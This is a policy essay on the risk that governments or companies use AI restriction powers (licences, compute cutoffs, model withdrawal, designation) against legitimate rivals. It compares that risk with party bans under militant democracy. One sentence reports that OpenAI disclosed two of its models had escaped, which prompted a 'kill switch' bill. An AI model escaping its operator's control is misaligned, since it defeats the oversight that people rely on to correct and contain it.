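# Can powers to restrict dangerous AI actors be kept from use against legitimate rivals?

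## What are these powers, and how can they be misused?

A restriction power is any power to stop or limit what an AI actor may build, run, sell or use. Governments hold most of these powers, and companies that control chips, cloud services or models hold some. These powers are effective because a company needs data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips to train a large model, which it often rents, and can sell the model only if the law allows it. The debate is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which laws often define by the computing power used to train them.

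A power to stop dangerous AI developers can also be used to stop legitimate rivals, meaning competitors or political opponents who do not pose the danger the power exists to address. Democracies have long faced the same difficulty with party bans. For AI, this became a practical question in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to take two models offline. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes this as the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, and predicts more such orders as systems grow more powerful. Londono (2026) argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits.

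### Four powers

Governments can revoke a licence, after which the holder must stop the licensed activity or break the law. Licensing reverses the usual burden of proof because, as *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) notes, an activity is unlawful until the applicant has proven otherwise. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal, distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. A development licence might depend on security against theft and on a risk assessment before each new training run. The proposal reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned that imposing it on the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. *Certified Safe* (2024) lists prominent supporters of licensing, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation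 RAND, who both spoke for it before the US Senate, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who put it into a bipartisan framework.

A compute cutoff denies an actor the chips or cloud services needed to train or run models, which halts the work even if no law restricts the model itself. Governments can do this through export controls, and chip and cloud companies can do it by refusing service. Export controls can take effect quickly. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of US law from about 2024, the Commerce Department can require a licence for a particular export by sending the company a private notice, called an is-informed letter, without first going through public rulemaking. On August 26, 2022, it sent the chipmaker Nvidia a letter that immediately imposed a licence requirement on certain chips bound for China and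 Russia.

Cloud companies can act just as quickly. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose having them enforce rules for governments, much as airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding. A provider already has its customers' billing records and basic data on how they use its hardware. Heim and colleagues argue that it could probably use these to work out whether a job is a large training run and how much computing power the job has consumed. It could then refuse a customer without a licence or disable a misbehaving system. Providers have cut customers off even without such a scheme. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites Amazon's cloud business, which banned the far-right social media site Parler after the January 6 attack on the US Capitol.

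Engineers could also build the cutoff into the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences issued as cryptographic keys, each of which unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the operator has used up that amount, the chip shuts down or slows until the operator obtains a new key. The licence provider could therefore cut off a disfavoured developer by declining to renew its licence, without anyone having to issue an order.

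Model withdrawal ends or suspends access to a model that a developer has released or is about to release, so every customer loses it at once. The developer can do this on its own initiative or a government can order it. Withdrawal works well if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but badly if other people already have its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on their machines. Some US lawmakers want an explicit power of this kind. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes an emergency order against a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

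Designation is a government's official finding that a named person or organisation is a security risk, with legal consequences. It works largely through third parties, who need permission to deal with the target or decide that dealing with it is no longer worth the trouble. For example, exporters need a licence to supply anyone on the US Entity List. In December 2022, according to the Institute for Law & AI, the Commerce Department added several major AI chip companies that it tied to the Chinese military. Designation can overlap with the power to cut off compute, because a designation followed by a refused licence amounts to a compute cutoff.

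### Why people want them

A capable model can help an attacker find flaws in software or, some fear, build a biological weapon. It can also act outside its operator's control. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems capable of catastrophic harm. The bill came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

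Ordinary law is slow by comparison. *Frontier AI Regulation* points out that supervisors impose penalties only after the fact, which is little use if the harm is large and quick. Control over computing power looks attractive for this reason. The amount a developer has determines how many copies of a model it can run, so cutting the supply could shrink a harmful deployment before liability is settled. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the June order it had received, but still said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process.

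A power fast enough to prevent a catastrophe, though, will usually harm a wrongly chosen target before anyone has checked the choice. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users lost access to one of the two models within about five hours of the White House's letter. Hardly any court could review the grounds for an order in that time.

### Error and capture

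A restriction can land on the wrong target in three ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

The most ordinary kind of misuse is honest error. Officials look for the danger the law describes but misread the evidence or act on too little of it. They would withdraw the order if someone showed them the mistake, so better testing and quick appeals help a lot.

Officials controlled by a political faction may misuse these powers deliberately, not because they lack information, to punish a critic, weaken an opponent or frighten others into compliance. There is a long record of such misuse outside AI. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 18 of the Convention*, which covers the ban on restricting rights for purposes the Convention doesn't permit, lists cases in which applicants accused governments of using lawful-looking measures to silence them or suppress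 political pluralism. In one case, decided in 2022, the Court examined whether Moldova had revoked a television channel's licence to stop its criticism of the government. Appealing to the same officials does not protect against this kind of misuse, so people outside the faction's control have to make the decision or at least review it.

An incumbent company can capture a regulator and turn its powers against competitors. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that licensing reduces the number of firms in a market and makes the remaining firms' products more alike. It repeats the economist Harold Demsetz's quip that utilities often sought regulation because of "the inconvenience of competition". It also grants that Altman's worries about safety are genuine. That seems right, and it is part of the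 difficulty, because a company can believe in a danger and also profit from the rule against it. Officials who follow the evidence in good faith can still serve a competitor if that competitor chooses which evidence reaches them. A cloud company that sells its own models doesn't need to capture a regulator, since it can itself cut off a competing developer.

These failures look much alike from outside. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the government singled Anthropic out in June "whether through ignorance or malice". The post could leave that question open because the effect on the company was the same, but anyone designing a safeguard has to decide which it was.

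### Two kinds of mistake

Authorities can err by restricting a harmless actor (a false positive) or by leaving a dangerous one alone (a false negative). If the quality of the evidence stays the same, a looser test for acting means fewer false negatives but more false positives. In an invented example, a regulator examines 100 AI developers, of whom 10 are dangerous and 90 harmless, and can choose among three tests.

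| Test for acting | Dangerous, restricted | Dangerous, left alone (false negatives) | Harmless, restricted (false positives) | Harmless, left alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict: proof of serious harm | 4 | 6 | 1 | 89 |
| Middle: good evidence of a dangerous capability | 7 | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| Loose: any reasonable suspicion | 9 | 1 | 36 | 54 |

Under the middle test, 9 of the regulator's 16 orders are against harmless developers. The regulator misjudges only a tenth of the harmless developers, but they far outnumber the dangerous ones. Under the loose test, 36 of 45 orders are against harmless developers.

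Moving from the middle test to the loose test stops 2 more dangerous developers and restricts 27 more harmless ones, or 13.5 for each dangerous one. The loose test is still the better choice if leaving a dangerous developer alone does more than 13.5 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. The ratio might be far higher than that for a model that could help start a pandemic, but it almost certainly isn't for a model that finds minor software flaws. Much of the disagreement about restriction powers is about this ratio and about how many of the 100 developers are dangerous.

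The table assumes an honest regulator whose mistakes are random, but a captured regulator can target rivals deliberately. Under the loose test, 45 developers qualify for an order, and a regulator with the staff to pursue ten can choose which ten. If all ten are rivals, each order still meets the legal test when a judge reviews it alone. A loose test therefore increases accidental errors and also gives a partisan official more developers to choose from. The official can spare friends on that list, including any who are dangerous, so capture produces false negatives as well as false positives.

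### Why motive is hard to prove

The obvious remedy, forbidding restrictions that officials impose for bad reasons, is hard to apply when a rival is also dangerous. Suppose a developer publicly attacks the government and also sells a model that writes working malware for anyone who asks. An order against the developer may be fully justified, even if the minister who signs it is glad to hurt a critic. A pretext, meaning a lawful reason given to hide the real one, is hardest to expose when the lawful reason is true.

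The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this problem in public employment in *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Doyle, a teacher without tenure, had told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress and had made obscene gestures at students. The school board cited both when it declined to rehire him. The lower courts ordered his reinstatement because the phone call, which was protected speech, had played a substantial part in the decision. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning because it would leave an employee better off for having spoken than if he had stayed silent. Under its test, the employee must first show that protected conduct was a motivating factor, and the employer may then show that it would probably have made the same decision anyway. Applied to AI, the rule would keep a reckless developer from gaining immunity by making speeches against the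 president.

The Strasbourg court instead weighs the state's purposes. When a state had both a legitimate purpose and an ulterior one, the court asks which was predominant, meaning which "truly actuated the authorities". A secondary bad motive is not a violation, but even a genuine legitimate purpose does not always save the state, because it may be a cover for the ulterior one. The predominant purpose can also change over time. In the leading example, reported in Civil.ge's *ECHR Grand Chamber Ruling into Merabishvili’s Pretrial Detention Case*, the court accepted that Georgia was justified at first in detaining Vano Merabishvili, a former prime minister, but found that the main purpose later became to get information from him on unrelated cases, including one against a former president. An order against an AI company could likewise begin as a precaution and later be kept in place as leverage.

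Both approaches need evidence about what officials wanted, and officials seldom write that down. *When is a State’s ‘Hidden Agenda’ Proven?*, a study of the Strasbourg cases since Merabishvili's, describes the problems of proof as complex. The Court gives weight to how determined the authorities were to reach a particular target, and to whether the case fits an established pattern of misuse. A pattern takes several victims to establish, so the first cannot rely on one as evidence.

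### The same-facts test

Each case that follows can be tested by asking whether the same facts would have led to the same order against an ally of the decision-maker. This is more practical than searching for a motive. American law on retaliatory arrests has a similar test. Under the rule as restated in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024), a person whom the police had probable cause to arrest normally cannot sue for retaliation, but can if there is objective evidence that the police did not arrest similar people who had not spoken out in the same way.

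Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, applied the same logic to the June order. He argued that if like cases deserve like treatment, the administration should have been sending letters to other laboratories whose models had advanced cyber capabilities. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among other models, could do what had alarmed the government. The comparison depends on that claim, which comes from the company under restriction. The test's main weakness is that an official can nearly always find some difference to point to, because there are few frontier developers and no two of their models are quite alike.

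For a company with restriction powers, an "ally" is its own AI division or a developer in which it holds a stake. A cloud provider fails the test if it cuts off a customer for a breach that it tolerates in its own laboratory, even if the breach is real.

A government that shuts down a dangerous rival but spares an equally dangerous friend fails the test, even though the rival was a real danger. The remedy is a second order against the friend. The test can detect capture but not honest error, because a regulator who would have made the same mistake against anyone still passes, so passing doesn't prove that an order was right.

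## What does the militant democracy debate say, and does it apply to AI companies?

Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the political rights of those who would abolish it, most drastically by banning their party. The decision to seek a ban often falls to politicians in office, who compete with that party for votes. Officials and companies with powers to restrict AI can have the same conflict of interest, so the long debate over party bans may offer answers. *The Case for Militant Democracy* (Pistor, 2025) shows that the debate continues, describing growing calls in Germany to ban the far-right Alternative für Deutschland while the far right presented itself as a victim of political persecution.

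### The Weimar case

Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer who left for the United States after the Nazis took power, named the doctrine. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*, Loewenstein (1937) argued that fascism was a technique for gaining power and not really an ideology. A fascist party formally obeyed the law, won seats, and used free speech and parliamentary immunity to discredit the institutions that protected it, while building a uniformed private army. Democratic governments felt unable to deny it the rights they gave every other party, so their own machinery became "the Trojan horse by which the enemy enters the city".

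His main evidence was the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that fell to Hitler in 1933. It had passed a law to protect itself in 1922, after the murder of the foreign minister Walther Rathenau, but Bavaria openly defied the law and hostile courts weakened it. Parliament renewed it in 1930 in a weak form. A national ban on political uniforms lasted less than two months in 1932, and some of the state governments responsible for enforcing it were reluctant to do so.

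Loewenstein concluded that democracies must defend themselves "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles", as they had done in wartime. His account of Weimar supports a narrower conclusion. The Republic had some powers to defend itself, but they failed largely because judges and officials sympathised with the people those powers were meant to restrain. With broader powers, the same judges and officials might still not have stopped Hitler, and they could have used those powers against the Republic's defenders.

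Loewenstein did little to keep such powers from being used against legitimate rivals. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937), he surveyed Europe's anti-fascist laws and reported, without complaint, that they usually left it to the government to decide which parties were subversive. Only some countries allowed an appeal to a court. He ended by calling for a "disciplined" or even "authoritarian" democracy in the hands of "liberal-minded men", a safeguard that depends on the character of those men.

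Such powers turned out very differently in the article's examples. Finland's government crushed the Communists and then used the same laws against the nationalist Lapua movement when it rebelled, which roughly meets the same-facts test. The Austrian chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss also began even-handedly, outlawing subversive movements of all kinds in 1933. But less than a year later he destroyed the Socialist party, which Loewenstein considered intensely loyal to the constitution.

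He condemned Dollfuss but praised Estonia, where President Konstantin Päts had used emergency powers against a fascist movement and then ruled through a single party. He thought this arrangement was clearly transitional, but Päts never lifted his ban on political parties and was still in power when the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940. The founder of the doctrine mistook a lasting dictatorship for a temporary defence, and a court or a newspaper could easily do the same.

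### Popper's paradox and Kelsen's refusal

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the problem its best-known form in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). His paradox of tolerance is that if a society tolerates everyone without limit, the intolerant will eventually destroy that tolerance. He therefore claimed a right to suppress the intolerant, but he thought it very unwise to do so while argument and public opinion could keep them in check.

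John Rawls later set a similar condition, quoted in *Against Militant Democracy* (Kouroutakis, 2025). The tolerant should curb an intolerant sect only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. This rules out both kinds of bad decision by officials, because a pretext is not sincere and an honest error usually lacks good enough reasons. But neither philosopher's condition settles who should judge whether it has been met, and a government with a pretext will claim to be sincere.

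Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist and the doctrine's most important opponent, rejected any such exception. *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* (Baume and Ragazzoni, 2026) quotes, in translation, a 1932 essay in which he admitted that democracy defends itself less than any other form of government, but held that a democracy that asserts itself against the will of the majority is no longer a democracy. He wrote that a democrat must stay "faithful to one's flag, even when the ship is sinking".

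Kelsen reached this position from the belief that nobody can prove a political value absolutely right, so nobody is entitled to impose one on everyone else. He considered majority vote the fairest way to decide because it leaves the fewest people living under rules they oppose. Since the minority may turn out to be right, it must be free to argue its case and become the majority. A government that bans a party for its aims denies it that chance. *Democratic equality and militant democracy* describes the underlying objection as one of political equality, because militancy takes from some citizens a right that others keep.

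Kelsen did allow the state to punish the use of force. He distinguished peacefully spreading an idea from preparing a coup, and conceded that the line between them might be hard to find. Baume and Ragazzoni consider this a serious weakness, along with his confidence that majorities would naturally restrain themselves and seek compromise. They also point out that he never weighed the costs of a ban against its benefits. He argued that bans are undemocratic whatever they achieve.

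### Narrower versions

Later defenders of militant democracy mostly responded by narrowing the power. Nitzschner's *Democratising militant democracy?* describes a common strategy of identifying the minimum that a democracy cannot do without, defending that, and leaving everything else open to politics.

Alexander Kirshner's *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014) starts from the premise that everyone has a right to participate, including people who want to abolish democracy. Antidemocratic opinions alone therefore do not justify a restriction. As Nitzschner explains, the state may step in only once someone interferes with other people's participation, and only to restore it. It may not intervene to build a better democracy. Kirshner calls the theory self-limiting because the right that justifies intervention also limits it. Even a justified ban has what he calls democratic costs, since members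 of the banned party lose something they were entitled to.

By Kirshner's standard, a ruling party that bans a harmless rival becomes the kind of actor democracy needs defending against, because the ban interferes with other people's participation. His theory gives grounds to condemn such a ban, but it cannot give anyone the power to stop it.

Rijpkema (2015), in *Weerbare democratie*, builds on a 1936 lecture by the Dutch constitutional lawyer George van den Bergh. People in a democracy can see the results of their decisions and reverse almost any mistake, but not a decision to abolish democracy, because it destroys the means of reversing it peacefully. A democracy may therefore resist that one decision. Rijpkema uses this argument to identify three things worth protecting: regular elections in which voters can judge the government, real competition between parties, and free speech. A party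 becomes a legitimate target only if it threatens them.

He considered a broader reading of van den Bergh, under which parties would have to endorse a list of principles such as freedom of religion and equality before the law. He rejected it partly because narrower grounds for a ban carry less risk of abuse. He also treats a ban as optional. As a rule of thumb, the state should wait until the danger from the party exceeds the harm a ban would do to democracy. It is usually too early to act when the party has only just formed, and too late once officials are counting the votes that will give it a majority.

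Rijpkema adds three procedural safeguards. Independent courts should decide on bans, preferably at more than one level. An international court should be able to review the result. Someone at a distance from politics should bring the case, so he dislikes the German system, in which the government and parliament can apply for bans. He prefers to leave this to the public prosecutor, as the Dutch do, although he admits that the prosecutor is only partly removed from politics because the office answers to a minister.

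Nitzschner objects that even these minimal theories favour existing institutions. If a country treats its current electoral system as the core of democracy, a proposal to replace that system can look like an attack on democracy. Similarly, if a legislature based AI safety rules on the methods of today's largest developers, a newcomer with a different and possibly safer method would be breaking them.

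### Who decides who the enemy is?

Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman revived part of Kelsen's case in *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017). Their main objection, as Baume and Ragazzoni describe it, is that a democracy defending itself against enemies must first decide who they are, and so who belongs to the political community. It cannot decide this by a vote, because it would have to know who belongs before it could hold one. Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman think no earlier rule can settle the question either, so whoever decides must do so arbitrarily.

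They warn that people with this power can exclude an ever wider range of competitors, including some who threaten nobody, and so end up "doing the work of the enemies of democracy for them". They also argue that self-government always carries some risk, and that measures to protect it must not be more dangerous than the threats they address.

Baume and Ragazzoni reply that democratic procedures can draw such lines. They cite a Swiss referendum of February 2020, in which voters extended the country's anti-racism law to cover discrimination based on sexual orientation. The example shows that citizens can vote on what conduct to forbid, but not that they can vote fairly on whom to expel, since everyone bound by the new law could vote in that referendum and the next one.

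The objection is strong against a power to declare certain people enemies and take away their political standing. It is much weaker against a rule about conduct, because the whole community can adopt such a rule without first deciding who belongs to it. Kirshner's theory comes close to such a rule, and Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman themselves would prohibit certain actions instead of certain actors. The claim about arbitrariness therefore defeats only those restriction powers that depend on who the target is, though it also seriously weakens the case for powers whose grounds are so vague that officials can apply them to whomever they like.

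The warning about misuse is harder to answer, because somebody has to apply even a precise rule, though precision reduces how many people an official can use it against. Niesen's *Anti-Extremism, Negative Republicanism, Civic Society* contrasts the Italian and German constitutions after the Second World War. Italy forbade only the re-creation of the Fascist party. Germany allowed a ban on any party that seeks to impair or abolish the "free democratic basic order", wording aimed at Communists as well as Nazis. An Italian government would struggle to use its clause against a socialist or a liberal, but also against a new movement that threatened democracy in a way Mussolini never tried.

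Rijpkema also defends bans by arguing that every democracy excludes its opponents somehow, citing the American two-party system, which leaves outsiders almost no chance. An open ban at least requires public reasons. This argument has some force for AI, where officials can pressure a company in private and a cloud provider can quietly refuse a customer. But a formal power helps only if it replaces the informal pressure, because officials who keep both can use whichever attracts less scrutiny.

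Some powers to restrict AI look more like rules of conduct, and others more like naming an enemy. An order to withdraw any model that gives working instructions for a biological weapon targets a capability, and a developer can comply by removing that capability. Designation targets the company itself, and the reasons may concern its owners, associates or attitude, which it may have no way to change. Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman's objection therefore applies most strongly to designation.

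### How likely must the danger be?

Even a precise description of the danger doesn't settle how probable it must be before a court can ban a party. *Analyzing The Risk Thresholds For Banning Political Parties After NPD II* (Hogan, 2022) compares three tests that European courts have used. Germany's constitutional court originally presumed that a party was dangerous if it had a concrete intention to pursue antidemocratic aims, however poor its prospects. In 2017 the court added a requirement, called potentiality, that there be "specific and weighty indicators" that the party could succeed. The European Court of Human Rights has a stricter test, which requires a sufficiently imminent risk to democracy.

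| Test | Tiny party with no prospects | Growing party, still far from power | Party close to power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presumed danger | Ban possible | Ban possible | Ban possible |
| Potentiality | No ban | Ban possible | Ban possible |
| Imminent danger | No ban | Usually no ban | Ban possible |

In all three rows, the party has antidemocratic aims. To judge potentiality, the German court looks at the party's present condition, its influence on society, its elected representatives and its methods. On that basis it declined to ban a neo-Nazi party that had about 6,000 members and no seats in the federal parliament.

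Hogan warns that a test based on prediction lets the authorities bring a plausible case against more parties. In Germany, only the government and the two chambers of parliament can apply for a ban, and a majority might do so either to protect democracy or to remove a competitor. Hogan still defends the potentiality test for Germany, because the constitution protects a fairly narrow set of principles and a well-insulated court has the final word. In a 2014 survey, 86% of Germans trusted that court, which makes it easier for the judges to rule against a majority. He considers the imminence test safer in countries with broader grounds for bans or weaker courts.

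Much of this disagreement depends on which test potentiality is compared with. It gives a government more room than the imminence test but less than the old German test, which allowed it to ban a party that had no hope of winning anything. Potentiality also has a drawback that a stricter forecast would not fix, because any test of this type exempts weak parties and applies to those that might win. A governing party gains little by banning a party nobody votes for, so the test rules out only the bans it would be least tempted to impose. Rules that apply only to the most capable AI models have the same effect. There are good safety reasons for them, but they focus the power to restrict on the companies whose removal would most benefit a competitor.

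Uncertainty also changes how potential targets behave. Hogan expects antidemocratic parties to stay small and cautious if they cannot tell when a ban becomes possible, and he counts this as a benefit. He warns that the uncertainty would be harmful if the legal ground for a ban were as broad as "public order", which Dutch law uses, because parties that support democracy would grow cautious too. "National security" is at least as broad a ground. An AI developer that cannot predict what will trigger an order may test its models more carefully, but it may also stop criticising the officials who could issue one.

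Very large harms make prediction a still weaker constraint. Rijpkema's rule of thumb, to wait until the danger exceeds the cost of acting, can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a developer is dangerous, *H* the harm from leaving a dangerous developer alone, and *C* the harm from restricting a harmless one. A restriction is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If *H* is 13.5 times *C*, the break-even ratio in the earlier example of 100 developers, the regulator should act once *p* passes about 7%. If *H* is 1,000 times *C*, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Officials could probably make a case at that level against almost any frontier developer, including rivals. The arithmetic is correct, so weighing harms alone cannot protect anyone when the feared harm is a catastrophe. A legislature that wants to protect legitimate rivals needs a minimum standard of evidence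 that stays the same however frightening the scenario is, such as the German demand for specific and weighty indicators.

### Are AI companies like parties?

Scholars have begun to extend militant democracy beyond political parties. Kouroutakis mentions a proposal to apply it to disinformation and radical speech on social media, largely by requiring the platforms to regulate themselves. Companies impose the restrictions under that proposal, but a frontier AI developer can also be the target of restrictions, and two features of party bans then apply directly.

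Banning a party and restricting an AI company raise two of the same problems. Whoever decides may have a conflict of interest, because they may gain from the exclusion. The evidence also concerns future conduct, so a court has to estimate what a party would do in office, and a regulator has to estimate what people would do with a model, or what the model might do by itself.

Van den Bergh's argument about irreversible decisions also applies to AI companies, perhaps better than any other in the debate. A society can repair most bad decisions about AI, but not one that leads to mass death. This is a good reason to have a power to intervene early, and an equally good reason to keep every order open to review, since a mistaken order could not otherwise be corrected.

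The differences matter more for the design of safeguards. Powers are harder to misuse when other people can check the evidence, and technical evidence can often be checked. Forecasts about a party rest on speeches, polls and membership figures, which experts can read in several ways. An evaluator can give a model a fixed set of hacking tasks, and another evaluator can repeat them on the same model and on its competitors. Kouroutakis describes party bans as based on the content of political speech, and no such measurement exists for that judgement. With AI, the same-facts test can be done by measurement. This protection fails if officials keep the results secret or if the only evaluator works for a competitor. Even good tests mostly measure what a model can do, so someone must still judge how many people would misuse it and whether its developer's safeguards will hold.

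A developer can usually switch a model back on after an order ends, whereas a party that misses an election cannot have it rerun, so a short mistake does less damage to a developer. But this may also make misuse easier, because officials can present an order as a pause, meet less resistance, and offer to lift it in return for something unrelated. The developer also won't fully recover if customers have signed contracts elsewhere in the meantime. And a company has fewer means of escape than a party. Loewenstein recorded several banned movements that came back under new names, among them the French Croix de Feu, which became the French Social Party. A developer without chips cannot do this, so a compute cutoff is more effective than a party ban against a dangerous target but also does more harm if the target is not dangerous.

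Companies also cannot object to restrictions on behalf of voters, as parties can, and this makes the restrictions easier to misuse. Niesen places the burden of justification on anyone who wants to restrict political association, because citizens take part in making the law largely through parties. No citizen loses a share in self-government when a company has to withdraw a product. Kelsen's objection mostly doesn't apply either, since voters can still elect a government that would allow the product again. Restrictions on AI companies are therefore, rightly, easier to defend in principle than party bans, but judges may also accept weaker reasons for them, including false ones. A company has a stronger claim if a government restricts it because of what its managers say or because of the political views in its model's output. Such restrictions threaten free speech and political competition,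 two of the three things that Rijpkema's theory protects.

A government may also be a customer of a developer it has the power to restrict, which it never is with a political party. This too makes misuse easier on the whole, because the government has a stake in the outcome even if no politician has a grudge. A ministry that wants better terms from a supplier can threaten to restrict it, and outsiders may mistake the contract dispute for one about safety. Dependence can also hold a government back, since it may not want to lose a tool its staff use every day. But that doesn't protect developers it buys nothing from, and it gives officials a reason to overlook real dangers in a favoured supplier's model.

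Finally, there are very few frontier developers, so a rule in general language can single one out. Legislators have long treated general wording as a safeguard. In 1936 the Swiss government proposed a bill that named the Communist party as dangerous, and after a strong public reaction it became a ban on all subversive movements. Yet Loewenstein also noted that the anti-communist laws of Finland, Latvia and Lithuania did not name their target, although everyone knew who it was. Kouroutakis would replace bans with neutral electoral rules that disadvantage any party with more enemies than supporters. Such rules are hard to aim at one party when dozens compete and their support shifts between elections.

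When there are only a handful of companies, a law can easily target one without naming it. A legislator who knows how much computing power each company used can set a threshold that only one has crossed, or choose a security requirement that only one fails to meet. But the small number also makes it practical for an honest regulator to test every frontier model before restricting any of them. An official who restricts one model without testing the others can't claim that there were too many to test.

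## How often have party bans hit legitimate opponents?

Party bans have a long enough record to test the fear that governments will use such powers against their rivals. In *Mapping ‘Militant Democracy’*, Bourne and Casal Bértoa found 52 bans in 20 of the 37 European democracies they surveyed from 1945 to 2015. Turkey accounts for 16 of the bans. The other 36 countries averaged one ban each over the seventy years, so most used the power rarely or never.

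The survey did not try to count how many of the 52 bans were abuses. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled against at least seven of them (13%), six in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. The real share of abuses is probably higher, because the court rules only on cases brought to it and some of the bans predate it. But a ruling against a ban shows only that the state went too far, which it can do by honest mistake as well as out of malice.

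### What the counts include

Bourne and Casal Bértoa counted only dissolutions, the most complete form of ban. They left out parties that a state refused to register or kept off the ballot, cases that failed in court, and dissolutions on technical grounds, such as too few members or irregular finances. They counted each banned successor as a new case, so Spain's action against one Basque movement adds six cases. Their count for Turkey starts in 1983. For France they used a sample, because French authorities dissolve parties and other associations by the same procedure.

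The resulting list ranges from the Nazi party in Austria in 1945 to a Turkish party banned for calling for debate about the Kurds. It also includes bans that the European Court of Human Rights later found unlawful, because the authors wanted to know when states ban parties, not whether they were right to.

Of the 52 bans, 19 took place in established democracies, 10 in new ones and 23 in "incomplete" ones, which hold fairly free elections but respect civil liberties poorly or exclude some groups. Established democracies mostly banned far-right parties (11 of 19 cases). Incomplete democracies mostly banned parties of regional or ethnic minorities (14 of 23), usually in the name of the state's unity. Such parties may threaten a country's borders without threatening its democracy, so bans on them are the most likely to have hit legitimate opponents.

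Half of the banned parties were minor, with at most one or two per cent of the vote. But 14 were big enough to affect elections or the formation of governments. One of these was Turkey's Welfare Party, the largest party in the country, which had recently led the government. A history of dictatorship made less difference than scholars had expected. Of the 26 countries with such a history, 15 had banned a party, compared with 5 of the other 11. With so few countries, that gap is too small to mean much.

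Botelho and Garoupa (2023), in *Regulating Parties by Constitutional Rules in Liberal Democracies*, studied constitutional rules on parties rather than actual bans. Their 37 countries are a different set, which includes the United States, Japan and several Latin American states. They describe party regulation as a trade-off between two mistakes, tolerating an antidemocratic party and restraining a democratic one. (They call the first a false positive and the second a false negative, the reverse of the labels in the earlier example of 100 developers.) They argue that restraining a democratic party is the worse mistake for a liberal democracy, which should therefore let parties form freely and punish misconduct afterwards.

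Their data fit this fairly well. Only 8% of the countries check whether a party is constitutional before registering it, while 76% can sanction or ban one later for antidemocratic activities. No country combines strong control beforehand with weak control afterwards. A licence to develop AI is also a check made beforehand, and few of these democracies apply one to parties.

Botelho and Garoupa also found that countries with higher freedom scores tend to regulate parties less, and that the proportionality of the voting system made no significant difference. I would give the first result little weight, because a freedom score partly reflects whether parties can organise freely. Neither result measures how often a country restrained the wrong party.

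### Five facts about eleven cases

Individual cases are more informative if one asks the same questions about each: who requested the ban, who decided, on what grounds, whether anyone outside the country reviewed it, and what the party's voters did next.

| Case | Who asked | Who decided | Ground | Outside review | The voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Socialist Reich Party, Germany, 1952 | Federal government | Constitutional court | Neo-Nazi aims | None | No successor won federal seats |
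| Communist Party, Germany, 1956 | Federal government | Constitutional court | Revolutionary aims, however remote | Complaint rejected, 1957 | Few remained; a new Communist party stayed tiny |
| National Democratic Party, Germany, 2017 | Upper chamber of parliament | Constitutional court, which refused | Antidemocratic aims, but no prospect of success | None needed | Party stayed legal |
| United Communist Party, Turkey, 1991 | Chief public prosecutor | Constitutional court | Its name and alleged separatism | Violation, 1998 | Party had barely begun |
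| Welfare Party, Turkey, 1998 | Chief public prosecutor | Constitutional court | Activities against secularism | Upheld, 2003 | An offshoot won the 2002 election |
| Democratic Society Party, Turkey, 2009 | Chief public prosecutor | Constitutional court | Threat to state unity, links to Kurdish militants | Violation, 2016 | Moved to successor parties |
| Batasuna, Spain, 2003 | Government and public prosecutor | Supreme Court | Part of a terrorist group's strategy | Upheld, 2009 | Many spoiled ballots, then a legal successor |
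| Thai Rak Thai, Thailand, 2007 | Attorney general | Tribunal set up after a coup | Electoral fraud | None | Successor won the next election |
| Future Forward, Thailand, 2020 | Election commission | Constitutional court | Illegal loan from its leader | None | Successor came first in 2023 |
| Move Forward, Thailand, 2024 | Election commission | Constitutional court | Campaign to amend the royal insult law | None | Its MPs joined a new party |
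| Cambodia National Rescue Party, 2017 | Interior ministry | Supreme Court | Alleged foreign-backed plot | None | No successor; ruling party won every seat |

In Germany, the government asked for both of the 1950s party bans. The Socialist Reich Party was openly neo-Nazi and had won 11% in a state election in Lower Saxony. The case against the Communist Party was weaker. The party had won 5.7% nationally in 1949 but only 2.2% in 1953, and the court banned it in 1956 for its long-term aims. It wanted a dictatorship but posed little danger by then, and judges using the 2017 test, which asks whether a party has a realistic chance of success, would probably not have banned it.

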